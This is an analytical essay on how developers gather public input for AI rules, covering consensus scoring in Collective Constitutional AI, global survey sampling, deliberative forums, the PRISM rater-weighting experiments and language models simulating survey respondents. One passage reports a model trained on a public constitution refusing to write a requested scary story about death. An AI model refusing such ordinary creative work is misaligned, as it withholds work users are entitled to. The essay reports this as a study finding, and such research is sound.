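The consensus score that determined which statements entered the constitution is the product of the opinion groups' rates of agreement. Polis, the voting website, maps participants so that people who vote alike are close together, then divides the map into these groups.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on three rules for a chatbot, and the program finds one group of 800 and another of 200.

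| Rule | Agreement in group of 800 | Agreement in group of 200 | Plain count | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never joke about religion | 95% | 40% | 84% | 0.38 |
| Say when an answer is uncertain | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| Offer simpler wording | 70% | 95% | 75% | 0.67 |

The consensus score reverses the order of the plain count because it gives both groups the same weight regardless of size. Eight more supporters raise agreement by 1 point in the large group but by 4 points in the small one, so one member of the small group affects the score as much as four members of the large one when the two groups agree equally often. Country weighting would produce the same ratio if the groups were countries. In Huang and colleagues' study, a member of the smaller group counted about 1.8 times as much as a member of the larger one (708 ÷ 386).

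Unlike a plain average of the groups, the score also penalizes disagreement between them. Agreement of 100% in one group and 50% in the other averages 75% and scores 0.50, while agreement of 72% in both averages 72% but scores 0.52. A group of any size can bring the score to zero if none of its members agree.

As with countries, the result depends on how people are grouped. If the program split the group of 200 into two halves with identical views, those 200 people would gain influence because their agreement would enter the product twice. The product for the rule against religious jokes would fall from 0.38 to 0.15, while the product for the rule on simpler wording would fall only from 0.67 to 0.63.

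Chance also affects the score, because nobody votes on every statement. If participants spread their 38,252 votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement got about 139 votes, roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. For a statement at the cut-off of 0.723, the margin of error would then be about 0.11. The median statement scored 0.70, so a fair number of statements probably passed or failed by chance.

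The formula favors rules that few participants object to. Huang and colleagues report that statements putting the common good above individual rights, and statements putting individual liberty above collective welfare, both failed because the groups did not agree on them. They also conclude that participants mostly agreed, citing a gap of 75 points between the "agree" and "disagree" shares on the median statement. That is true of the statements as a whole, but the constitution gives a model little guidance when liberty and the common good conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

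### What the constitution did to a model

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the public's principles by training two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model scored 72.3% on general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. They slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, by a margin that implies it would win about 53% of comparisons. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability.

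Another test compared the models' answers with Americans' answers in opinion polls. The public model matched Americans less closely than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the result doesn't count against the exercise, because people who want an impartial chatbot don't want it to repeat their own politics. That is a good reason not to judge such models by how closely their opinions match a poll.

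Voters can't always foresee how a model will apply their words. One principle favored the response that is "least scary". The public model refused a request for a very scary story about death, while the standard model began writing one. Participants who wanted an AI that isn't scary may not have wanted it to refuse to write scary stories. Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples of model behavior before they vote. OpenAI did this two years later.

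The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. The experiment's models shared the design of Claude Instant 1.2, a 2023 model that Anthropic has since replaced. Later researchers reused the constitution for further training, and the Collective Intelligence Project moved on to regular international surveys.

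### Global Dialogues

Global Dialogues surveys about 1,000 people on AI roughly every two months. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study Prolific published about its own work, describes the recruitment. Prolific groups countries into regions and gives each region places in proportion to its population. If Southeast Asia has 8.5% of the world's people, it gets 8.5% of the sample. Where Prolific has many members, it also balances the sample by country and sex. Where it has few, anyone in the region can take a place until all the places are filled.

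The regional quotas achieve much of what population weighting would, but places are first come, first served, so participants from one country can take up its neighbors' share. Participants then join a session of about 30 minutes in one of seven languages on Remesh, a platform that translates what they write. They answer questions, write their own views and vote on other people's. An algorithm uses the votes to rank the written answers by how widely people agree with them.

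Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how well seven rounds matched the world's population. Hadfield works at the Collective Intelligence Project. If pᵢ is the share of the sample in category i and qᵢ is that category's share of the population, then

score = 1 − ½ × Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|

A perfect match scores 1. If half the population is rural but only 10% of the sample is, the score is 1 − ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6, so 40% of respondents would have to be in a different category for the sample to match the population.

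| Categories | Average score over seven rounds |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
| Country | 0.60 |
| Country and religion | 0.50 |
| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 |

The sample matches the population well on broad categories such as gender and continent, but less well on finer ones. The score of 0.34 in the last row is low partly because that row has 2,699 categories, and even a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 would score only 0.79.

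Hadfield and Konya also report how much weighting to correct the mismatch would reduce the effective sample size. Weighting a typical round of 1,075 respondents by country, gender and age would give an effective size of about 350 by Kish's formula. They put it at only 189, because just over half of the respondents fell into categories that matched the population data, and this raises the margin of error from 3 points to about 7. If the weights correct for urban and rural homes instead, the effective size is about 96, since few rural people take online surveys.

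The World Values Survey scores lower on the same measure, at 0.20 for country, gender and age, because it covers fewer countries per wave, but its effective sample size is about 5,700. Neither number measures whether a 30-year-old Kenyan woman who joined Prolific thinks like other Kenyan women of her age. Hadfield and Konya acknowledge this problem, which is the larger worry given how differently two American panels answered questions about AI.

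### Findings that don't always match

Published participant totals differ. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* gives more than 6,000 people across seven rounds, while the same organization's *Democracy and AI* gives over 10,000 across six rounds in 2025. Hadfield and Konya's counts for seven rounds add up to 7,522. Theirs is the only breakdown by round, so 7,522 is probably the best figure.

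One of the best-known findings also differs across three sources. Banks reports that 58% of participants trust their chatbot and 30% trust their elected representatives. In *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% is the share who trust chatbots *more* than representatives, and 37% think AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives. In *Democracy and AI*, the share who think AI could make better decisions is 58%. Banks's version may be the original, and the later ones may have attached the number to the wrong question, but anyone citing it should check the published data.

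Other findings are closer to rules for how AI should behave. Only 28% agreed that an AI system should override rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. About 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, but only 17% found AI romantic partners acceptable.

The figures on use can't describe the whole world. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly. Only about 76% of the world's people are online, so for this figure to hold worldwide, about 88% of them would have to use AI this way (67 ÷ 76). More likely, Prolific's members use AI unusually often. If so, they may also view AI companions more favorably than other people do.

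The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States have used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It doesn't name any rule that they changed as a result. Its clearest product is a set of tests for models. In a related American exercise, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped to produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for political bias, with more than 70% consensus across the three groups. The organizers chose these groups by politics in advance, so the result didn't depend on how a program divided the voters.

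For 2026, the organization planned to expand into more countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It also planned to question the same people repeatedly, which would help separate real changes of opinion from changes in who takes part.

### Seventeen raters per prompt

OpenAI's exercise went further toward changing a rule in force. It followed pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which OpenAI mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025. About a third of the main study's participants lived in the United States, which has 4% of the world's people. An average of about 17 people judged each prompt. If each prompt's judges had this mix of countries, fewer than 6 were in the United States and about 11 were spread over 18 other countries, less than one per country. Researchers can use the results to find preferences that English readers around the world share, but not to determine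 whether people in Kenya and Japan want different answers to the same question.

People agreed most with OpenAI's rules on honesty, fairness and objectivity. OpenAI reports that disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The resulting edits covered political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

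The reasoning model that drafted edits for OpenAI also tested whether each one would bring the Spec closer to the crowd's rankings. A researcher who drafted edits by reading the answers worked more slowly but caught more. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice an indirect hint of suicide, which the automated method missed. Proposals were less likely to succeed if they concerned rules with more authority within the Spec.

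Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the participants' criteria also reflected other people's preferences. They had 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. The criteria predicted a little over 60% of individual choices between two replies, for newcomers and earlier participants alike, and matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore applied beyond the people who wrote them, but a reply that suits the average person still disappoints many individuals.

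OpenAI's method gives small groups less protection than Polis does. Participants could write their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated them, so one person's good idea could not gather support. The shorter version of the scorecard keeps up to four criteria with the highest average ratings, so a criterion that matters greatly to one person in ten will rarely be included. Hitzig and colleagues say that this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

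### Eighty thousand users and fifty thousand Americans

Anthropic has surveyed far more people, but only its own customers. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people talked with an interviewer built on Claude in one week of December 2025. They came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Anthropic had earlier tried the interviewer on 1,250 professionals. The number of languages is an advantage over OpenAI's exercise, and open questions let people raise subjects that no questionnaire had listed.

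The frame, however, is people who already use Claude and were willing to talk to it. Sim's *81,000 People Share their Views on AI* reports that 3,219 interviews came from Britain. That is 4% of the total, though Britain has less than 1% of the world's people. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* reports that the most common worry was that chatbots make mistakes, at 27%, followed by job losses and the loss of human autonomy at 22%.

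Anthropic's second large study, the Public Record survey (Anthropic, 2026), included people who don't use AI, so it can be used to estimate how much a survey of users misses. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over for the study. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, large or small, and then weighted the results to the national population. The stated margin of error is 0.6 points, which implies an effective sample size of about 27,000. As with any opt-in panel, that margin reflects only random error.

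In this survey, 64% of respondents worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who use AI at work every day and 70% of those who never use AI. Surveying only daily users at work would have underestimated this worry by 10 points. On other questions, excluding everyone else makes little difference. For example, 74% of people who use AI daily both at work and at home want the government involved in regulating it, compared with 71% of all respondents. Coverage error depends on the question, so a developer can't measure it on one question and apply the result to others.

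The two studies' percentages for job losses, 22% and 64%, are not comparable because the interviewer let people name their own worries, while the survey asked about each of 20 listed worries. Both studies also deal mostly with hopes and fears. A developer can learn from them which problems people want solved, but rarely how a model should answer a given request.

### What discussion adds, and what it costs

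None of these exercises gave people much time to talk to each other. Meta's community forums did. The company ran them with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses a method called deliberative polling:

1. Organizers recruit a sample that resembles the population and give it a questionnaire.
2. Participants read briefing material with arguments for and against several proposals.
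3. They discuss the proposals in small groups and put questions to experts.
4. They answer the same questionnaire again.

Meta's first large forum, in 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people in 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Its 2023 forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, or nearly 400 per country, far more than Global Dialogues has in most places. Most participants accepted chatbots behaving in human-like ways and using past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users know. Meta treated the results as advice. Stanford has since organized an Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum, which the Collective Intelligence Project lists among its partners.

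Discussion is most useful when a rule has side effects that people overlook at first. For example, OpenAI notes that its participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. Participants could raise side effects like these, or the risk of large-scale manipulation, in an hour's discussion. Huang and colleagues think discussion would have produced more reflective answers than votes on separate statements.

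One drawback of a weekend forum is that fewer kinds of people will come. Suppose 30% of a country are AI enthusiasts, and 70% of enthusiasts and 40% of others want chatbots to give medical diagnoses, so national support is 49%. If 60% of the forum's participants are enthusiasts, support on its first questionnaire is 58%. Discussion then makes everyone more cautious, and support drops by 10 points in both groups. The forum ends at 48%, but if the whole country had taken part, support would have ended at 39%.

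The forum measures the change in opinion accurately but the final level poorly. If organizers asked participants beforehand how much they like arguing with strangers, and know how common that is in the country, they can weight the final result, which would bring it to 39%. This correction fails if people who enjoy such arguments also change their minds more or less easily than others.

Group deliberation also reduces precision, because people who have spent hours in the same group tend to end up with similar answers, as neighbors do in a household survey. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1 between members' final answers, 1,000 participants give about the same precision as 526 independent respondents (1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1)).

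A third limitation is that after a weekend of briefings, the participants no longer resemble the public, most of whom have never thought about the matter. Supporters see this as the purpose of the method, because they want to know what people would think if they had time and information. A developer can reasonably give these informed opinions more weight on complicated rules. But users who never attended may still dislike the rules, and their first reaction is arguably what matters for a chatbot's tone or manners.

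Some consultations give up representativeness to hear from people whom panels miss. *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority* (Boy, 2025) collects observations from UNDP teams in 16 countries. The team in Guinea found that people with little digital experience described using AI assistants as "talking to robots" and feared not knowing who controlled them. Of 211 people in Trinidad and Tobago, 46% trusted AI with decisions that could affect lives and 42% did not, a difference well within the margin of error. Boy calls such findings signals, not representative views. They are useful for deciding what to ask, and few large exercises involve the public at that stage.

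### Who sets the agenda

Organizers write the questions, which gives them influence that weighting cannot correct. In OpenAI's exercise, the company chose the prompts and generated all four replies to each. In Global Dialogues, AI companies and governments can submit questions. Polis comes closest to an open agenda because participants write the statements.

Huang and colleagues started the vote with 21 statements of their own because people in pilots without examples were confused and proposed rules outside the exercise's scope. They think this is unlikely to have made a material difference, since the final vote had 275 statements. But at least nine of the constitution's 75 principles (12%) repeat or incorporate one of the 21 statements, which made up less than 8% of the total. These include the principles on torture, racism and threats to humanity.

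The seeds probably affected the wording of the constitution more than its direction. Participants could vote them down, and the constitution includes nothing about obeying the user or supporting democracy, both of which the team had proposed. Many people would also have thought of a rule against racism without seeing one among the seeds.

The second common complaint, that each country has too few participants, is harder to answer. The seventh round of Global Dialogues had 1,022 participants in 65 countries, or about 16 per country. A national result from 16 people has a margin of error of around 25 points. The organizers don't need national results to report a global one, and Hadfield and Konya are right that even a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 would leave gaps. The problem is that the Collective Intelligence Project calls the project "the world's most representative signal" of what people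 want from AI. It can arguably claim to cover countries better than the World Values Survey, but not to be more precise or to better reach people without internet access.

### "Surveys Considered Harmful?"

A more basic criticism is that surveys treat the public as a source of data. Tahaei and colleagues make this criticism partly by examining their own work. In 2023 they recruited 300 people on Prolific, 50 in each of six countries on six continents, to write about the benefits and risks of AI. They tested the questions in advance, consulted people who knew the countries and paid $5 for a survey that took 22 minutes on average. After removing responses that failed attention checks or looked copied or AI-generated, they had 282 left.

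The researchers argue that advertising a study "across six continents" would have misled readers, because about 50 English speakers from an online platform cannot represent Chile, let alone South America. In their review of 44 papers, 10 did not report where the participants came from, 35 did not report whether anyone was paid, and 15 did not disclose their funding.

Tahaei and colleagues name Collective Constitutional AI and the Moral Machine among projects that assume surveys can capture diverse perspectives in context. Participants are usually paid to answer once and never learn the results. They cannot dispute the researchers' summary or settle conflicts among themselves. Tahaei and colleagues want researchers to design surveys with the communities concerned, so that people can object to a question before thousands of others have to answer it.

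The evidence supports part of this. The review measures what papers report, so a study may have run a pilot that its paper doesn't mention. It covers academic publications, mostly from a two-year period, and excludes work by organizations such as Pew, which document their methods far better. It also does not test whether surveys designed with communities give more accurate results. A community's representatives may differ from its other members, so who takes part is still a problem.

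The main exercises are more open than most of the papers in the review. Huang and colleagues, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project all published their participants' answers, so outsiders can try other weights or another consensus formula. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to participants, and Huang and colleagues did not ask their participants whether the trained model behaved as those participants had wanted. A short follow-up survey in each exercise would have done this at little cost.

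### No duty to act

In each of these exercises, the developer kept the final decision. The Collective Intelligence Project asks its "committed audiences" only to take the public's voice into account. Tahaei and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lara Groves and colleagues, who found that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic often put business interests before society's needs when they consult the public.

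OpenAI responds that its reviewers have to consider risks that participants could not see. That justifies rejecting some proposals, but it doesn't justify failing to tell the public how large a majority a proposal needs. A developer could promise in advance to adopt any proposal above a set consensus score unless it publishes a safety reason for refusing.

The Collective Intelligence Project hopes that by 2027 governments and AI companies will routinely use public input when they decide whether to release or buy a model. Low public trust gives companies their own reason to bind themselves to that input. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, while 43% trusted independent experts.

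## Experiments with reweighted data and simulated respondents

Public exercises differ in their questions, countries and formulas, so comparing their results can't show how much the choice of participants mattered. An experiment can show this by changing only whose answers count. Two such experiments use PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings that also records each rater's background.

### Choosing a model with different raters

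For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023. The participants include British and American samples of at least 300 people each, which roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers recruited the rest through 33 national studies, with quotas meant to give each world region similar numbers. All participants had to speak English, and as a whole they are disproportionately white, Western and educated.

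Each participant held about six short conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something that divides their community. Up to four of 21 language models replied to each opening message, usually in 50 words or fewer. Participants rated the replies on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

The ranking of the models depends on who rates them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 drops four places among Americans, a small Llama model drops seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model gains seven in Africa. Some of this movement is probably due to chance, because each region outside Britain and the United States supplied perhaps one or two hundred people. Kirk and colleagues found that with random samples of 100 people, almost any of the ten best models could rank first.

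Their last experiment is more informative because it measures who is satisfied with the result. They repeatedly drew panels from the American sample, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited various groups. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the full sample, while others had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

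Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Panels of men made worse choices for the whole sample than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of white people made better choices for the whole sample than mixed panels did, but worse choices for participants who were not white.

That last result can happen whenever two models are almost tied overall. Suppose a majority of 75% rates model X at 70 and model Y at 66 on average, while the minority rates X at 60 and Y at 70. Across everyone, X leads by only 67.5 to 67.0. If the difference between each person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 30 points, a mixed panel of 100 people picks X 57% of the time, while a panel of the same size drawn only from the majority picks it 91% of the time.

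| Panel of 100 | Chance of picking X | Average satisfaction, everyone | Average satisfaction, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 57% | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Majority only | 91% | 67.5 | 60.9 |

A developer that looked only at overall satisfaction would conclude that leaving out the minority had helped.

Even the most popular model in the American sample usually wasn't participants' first choice. When it appeared beside three randomly chosen models, participants rated it highest 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. The models are now long out of date, and the panels chose among finished models, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would change if different people had trained it.

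### What the participants asked for

Ratings also don't show why someone prefers a reply. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed the short instructions that PRISM's participants wrote for an ideal AI. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, friendliness and kindness in 23%, and usefulness and politeness in 22% each.

People who asked for truth often meant different things by it. Some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted facts that some people find offensive. Other requests directly contradicted each other. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behavior, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned safety guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% didn't.

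The makeup of the sample affects these percentages, but not by much. Men were 12.5 points less likely to ask for friendliness, so a sample with 70% men instead of 50% would understate the share of people who ask for it by about 2.5 points. People with a graduate degree were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, so raising their share of the sample from 10% to 40% would increase the percentage for truthfulness by about 3 points. Truthfulness would still be the most common request in either case.

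These estimates are rough. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, and the researchers describe the group comparisons as exploratory. Unprompted requests also reflect what is on people's minds, so the other 51% may want truthful answers too but take them for granted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale count only one African country and two South American ones in the sample, which is another reason to be careful with the regional rankings.

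They also checked 50 of the conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. Two cases prove little, but they illustrate how training a model on people's ratings could make it less truthful than those people asked it to be.

### Training on a panel drawn by lottery

Sana and colleagues used PRISM to test what happens when different raters train a model. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization or DemPO, borrows from citizens' assemblies, which choose their members by lottery:

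1. Start with the pool of people who volunteered, in this case the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable comparisons.
2. Set quotas from population figures. The panel had to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with each group's share within 10% of its target (a target of 20% allows 18% to 22%).
3. Find a lottery over all the panels that meet the quotas. The program makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.
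4. In the "hard" version, draw one panel and train only on its members' choices. In the "soft" version, keep everybody and weight each rater by their chance of selection.

Suppose a pool has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, while the population is 40% graduates. A panel of 10 needs 4 graduates and 6 non-graduates to match the population. Each graduate then has a 4 ÷ 80 = 5% chance of selection and each non-graduate a 6 ÷ 20 = 30% chance, so in the soft version a non-graduate counts six times as much as a graduate.

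If 70% of the graduates and 40% of the non-graduates prefer blunt answers, support is 64% in the unweighted pool and 52% in the weighted pool. By Kish's formula, the weights reduce the effective sample size from 100 to 50. The hard panel's expected support is also 52%, but because it has only 10 people, the result from any single panel could be far from that figure.

The scarcest group also limits the size of the panel. If 60% of members must be non-graduates and only 20 non-graduates are available, the panel can have at most 33 members. For the same reason, Sana and colleagues could not build a panel larger than 145, even with raters from other countries. Only 56 of the 145 came from PRISM's American study.

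They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the untrained model with four trained versions: one that used the whole pool, one that used PRISM's American sample, and the hard and soft versions. They tested all five against the 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, which a separate group of Americans had voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, which produced 15,000 rankings. The table shows the results for the largest model.

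| Version | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Whole pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| Untrained | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the whole-pool version, the hard version won 61.8% of the time and the soft version 52.0%. The order was the same for all three model sizes.

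I think the evidence supports a weaker claim than Sana and colleagues' conclusion that representative raters bring a model closer to the public's values. They prove that the soft version's training target equals the hard version's average target over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness explained the hard panel's success, the soft version should have done about as well, with less noise, but it barely did better than using the whole pool.

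Other differences could explain the gap. All versions got the same number of training steps, so the hard version went through its small dataset about 20 times and the whole-pool version only twice. In the table, versions trained on fewer comparisons rank higher. Sana and colleagues partly addressed this by stopping the two small-data versions earlier, when their parameters had changed about as much as the others'. The ranking stayed the same, but the hard version had still gone through its data about 12 times. They also drew only one panel, which may have been unusually good by chance. Training on several random panels of 145 people without quotas would help to separate these explanations, but they report no such control.

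The comparison between the soft version and the whole pool is cleaner because both use the same people and replies, but the two versions still differ in two ways. The soft version averages each rater's comparisons and then applies the lottery weights, while the whole-pool version counts every comparison equally. Some of the 2-point gain over an even split could therefore come from the averaging, which reduces the influence of the raters who made the most comparisons.

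The test relies on GPT-5.2's reading of the principles. The model's repeated rankings mostly agreed with each other, which shows that it is a consistent judge but not that Americans would rank the answers the same way. The experiment shows that changing the raters or their weights can measurably change what a model writes. It did not test whether the people the weights are meant to represent would prefer the new model.

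The available replies also limit such training. Zhang and colleagues found that standard methods applied to PRISM could not learn the two scales of values from their YouGov survey, because PRISM's replies were too similar to one another.

### Scoring models against national surveys

National surveys include many people who have never rated a chatbot's replies for researchers. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used such surveys to build GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. They gave the questions to a language model and compared the probability it assigned to each answer with the share of people in each country who chose that answer. The similarity score, averaged over the questions, is 1 if the two sets of percentages match and 0 if they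 don't overlap at all.

A 2023 Anthropic model gave answers most similar to those of survey respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Telling it to answer as someone from a particular country made its answers more similar to that country's, but sometimes produced a caricature. For example, about 31% of Russian respondents said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when told to answer as a Russian.

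Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, extended this work to eight models and 66 countries with 144 World Values Survey questions. They asked each model to state the percentages directly and used a different score:

score = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers) ÷ (number of options − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set of answers into the other. On a yes-or-no question, it is the gap between the two percentages, so a model that predicts 90% "yes" where 60% of people say "yes" has a distance of 0.30 and a score of 0.70.

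GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862, which on yes-or-no questions would mean missing by about 14 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, and its answers were not especially close to China's.

That average weights every country equally. GPT-5 scored 0.835 for China, which has somewhat under 30% of the surveyed countries' population. If the average for the other countries stayed the same, weighting by population would lower GPT-5's overall score to about 0.854. The change is small because most countries' scores are fairly close together.

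The order in which researchers average can matter much more. Suppose 90% of people in country A and 10% in country B say "yes", and A has 80% of their combined population. One model predicts 50% "yes" in both countries, and another predicts 90% in both.

| Way of scoring | Model at 50% | Model at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Country A alone | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Country B alone | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.60 | 0.60 |
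| Average weighted by population | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Score against the countries' average answer | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Averaging the scores for countries A and B gives the same result for a model that fits neither country and one that fits A perfectly and B very badly. With population weighting, the model that copies A scores higher. If the answers are averaged first, the model that matches neither country gets a perfect score. Liu and colleagues judge which countries a model favors against an average human answer, so their results on over- and under-alignment depend on that choice of standard.

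National averages also hide disagreement within countries. In an evenly split country, a model that predicts 50% "yes" gets a perfect score, yet any single answer it gives will disagree with half the population. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares ten models with individual Europeans instead of national averages and reports overall scores of 0.581 to 0.745. Agreeing with individuals is a harder test, so the lower scores don't mean that the models are worse.

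Survey weights can change the benchmark as well. The formulas in both GlobalOpinionQA and Liu and colleagues' study count every respondent in a country equally, which discards the corrections that survey teams make for unequal chances of selection. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, applies the surveys' own demographic weights first. The choice of metric also matters. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that different metrics agree well for some models and poorly for others.

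### Language models in place of people

If a model can predict how people in a country would answer, a survey team might use it to estimate the answers of those who didn't respond. The usual method is to describe a person to the model, for example a 67-year-old woman from Argentina with a primary education, and ask how she would answer.

Instructions like these improve national scores. When Liu and colleagues told eight models to answer as someone from China, the average score for China rose from 0.812 to 0.836. It rose to 0.859 when they also asked in Chinese. Durmus and colleagues had found no such benefit from translation, perhaps because they used an older model or read its answers differently. Adding five examples of real Chinese survey results, which requires having survey data, raised the score to 0.877.

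*Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) tested simulated respondents against small samples of real ones. Six models answered 15 questions from the World Values Survey as people from Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. The simulated average differed significantly from the human one in 94% of the 90 comparisons. Because large samples make even tiny differences significant, this percentage doesn't indicate how large the differences were.

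Their second test is more useful. They drew random samples of real respondents and counted how often a sample's average was closer to the full survey's result than the simulated average was.

| Real respondents | How often they beat the simulation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | Over 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

By this measure, a simulated sample is as accurate as a random sample of between one and two people. If answers follow a bell curve, being less accurate than a single person 47.5% of the time implies a typical error of about 0.6 standard deviations, or 1.6 points on a ten-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 2.5. If every question had an error that large, a sample of 16 people would be more accurate than the simulation about 99% of the time. The actual share was lower, so the simulation must have been much closer on some questions than on others.

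The comparison favors the real respondents in one way, because they came from the same survey that supplied the correct answers and so had no coverage error or non-response bias relative to it. Ivetta and colleagues also tried lopsided samples, such as people from a single social class and education level. Most of these still beat the simulation more than half the time, but everyone in them had agreed to take the survey.

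### Errors by group

Simulating people missing from a survey requires accurate answers for particular groups, which is harder than matching a national average. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Population Fidelity* with questions on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. They sorted World Values Survey respondents in five countries into up to 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Then they had language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, answer as members of each group. Combining several models, versions and ways of reading the answers gave them 164 sets of results.

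The simulation's median accuracy for groups was 0.832, on the same kind of scale as Liu and colleagues' score. On a yes-or-no question, that would be an error of about 17 points. For comparison, da Silva and colleagues calculated the accuracy of ignoring every trait and giving all the groups the survey's average answer. This method scored between 0.848 and 0.915, depending on the question, and was at least as accurate as the simulation in 157 of the 164 cases.

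These results weigh against using simulated people to correct for non-response, because the models usually did no better than the crude assumption that missing respondents think like everyone else. However, the comparison favored that assumption because the survey average included answers from every group. A team running a real survey would have an average that leaves out any group it failed to reach.

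The models also simulated differences between the wrong groups. Da Silva and colleagues measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the survey and in the simulation, then checked whether the same pairs were far apart in both. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1, and the median was 0.06. Some of the survey's groups were probably small, and chance differences between them would lower the correlation, but chance is unlikely to be the main reason it was so low. The released models usually made the groups too similar, and in the few cases where they exaggerated differences, they rarely did so for the pairs that were far apart in the survey.

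Training a model on real survey answers may help, depending on the goal. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites 2025 work in which such training greatly improved a model's match with the World Values Survey. Da Silva and colleagues trained six models on German or Mexican answers to other questions. The Mexican training moved the models toward the average Mexican answer, but neither the Mexican nor the German training helped them reproduce the pattern of differences between groups. The prompts and training data were in English, so training in Spanish or German might work better.

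### Simulating the people whom surveys miss

All these experiments compare simulated answers with those of people who took part in a survey, so they can't directly measure the error for people who didn't. There are reasons to expect that error to be larger.

One reason is that people who are offline or can't read write little of the text a language model learns from, so the model has to rely on what others have written about them. The available comparisons fit this explanation. Ivetta and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT matched survey answers better in Western, English-speaking and developed countries than elsewhere. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that Americans aged 65 or over were among the groups that models represented least well by default. Online surveys also often miss older people and people in poorer countries.

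Survey data can't easily close this gap. A team could train the model on real answers from the missing group, but it would have few or no such answers. Training on answers from the members who did respond has the same weakness as reweighting them, because a description such as "woman, 67, primary education" doesn't specify whether the model should simulate someone who answers surveys or someone who doesn't.

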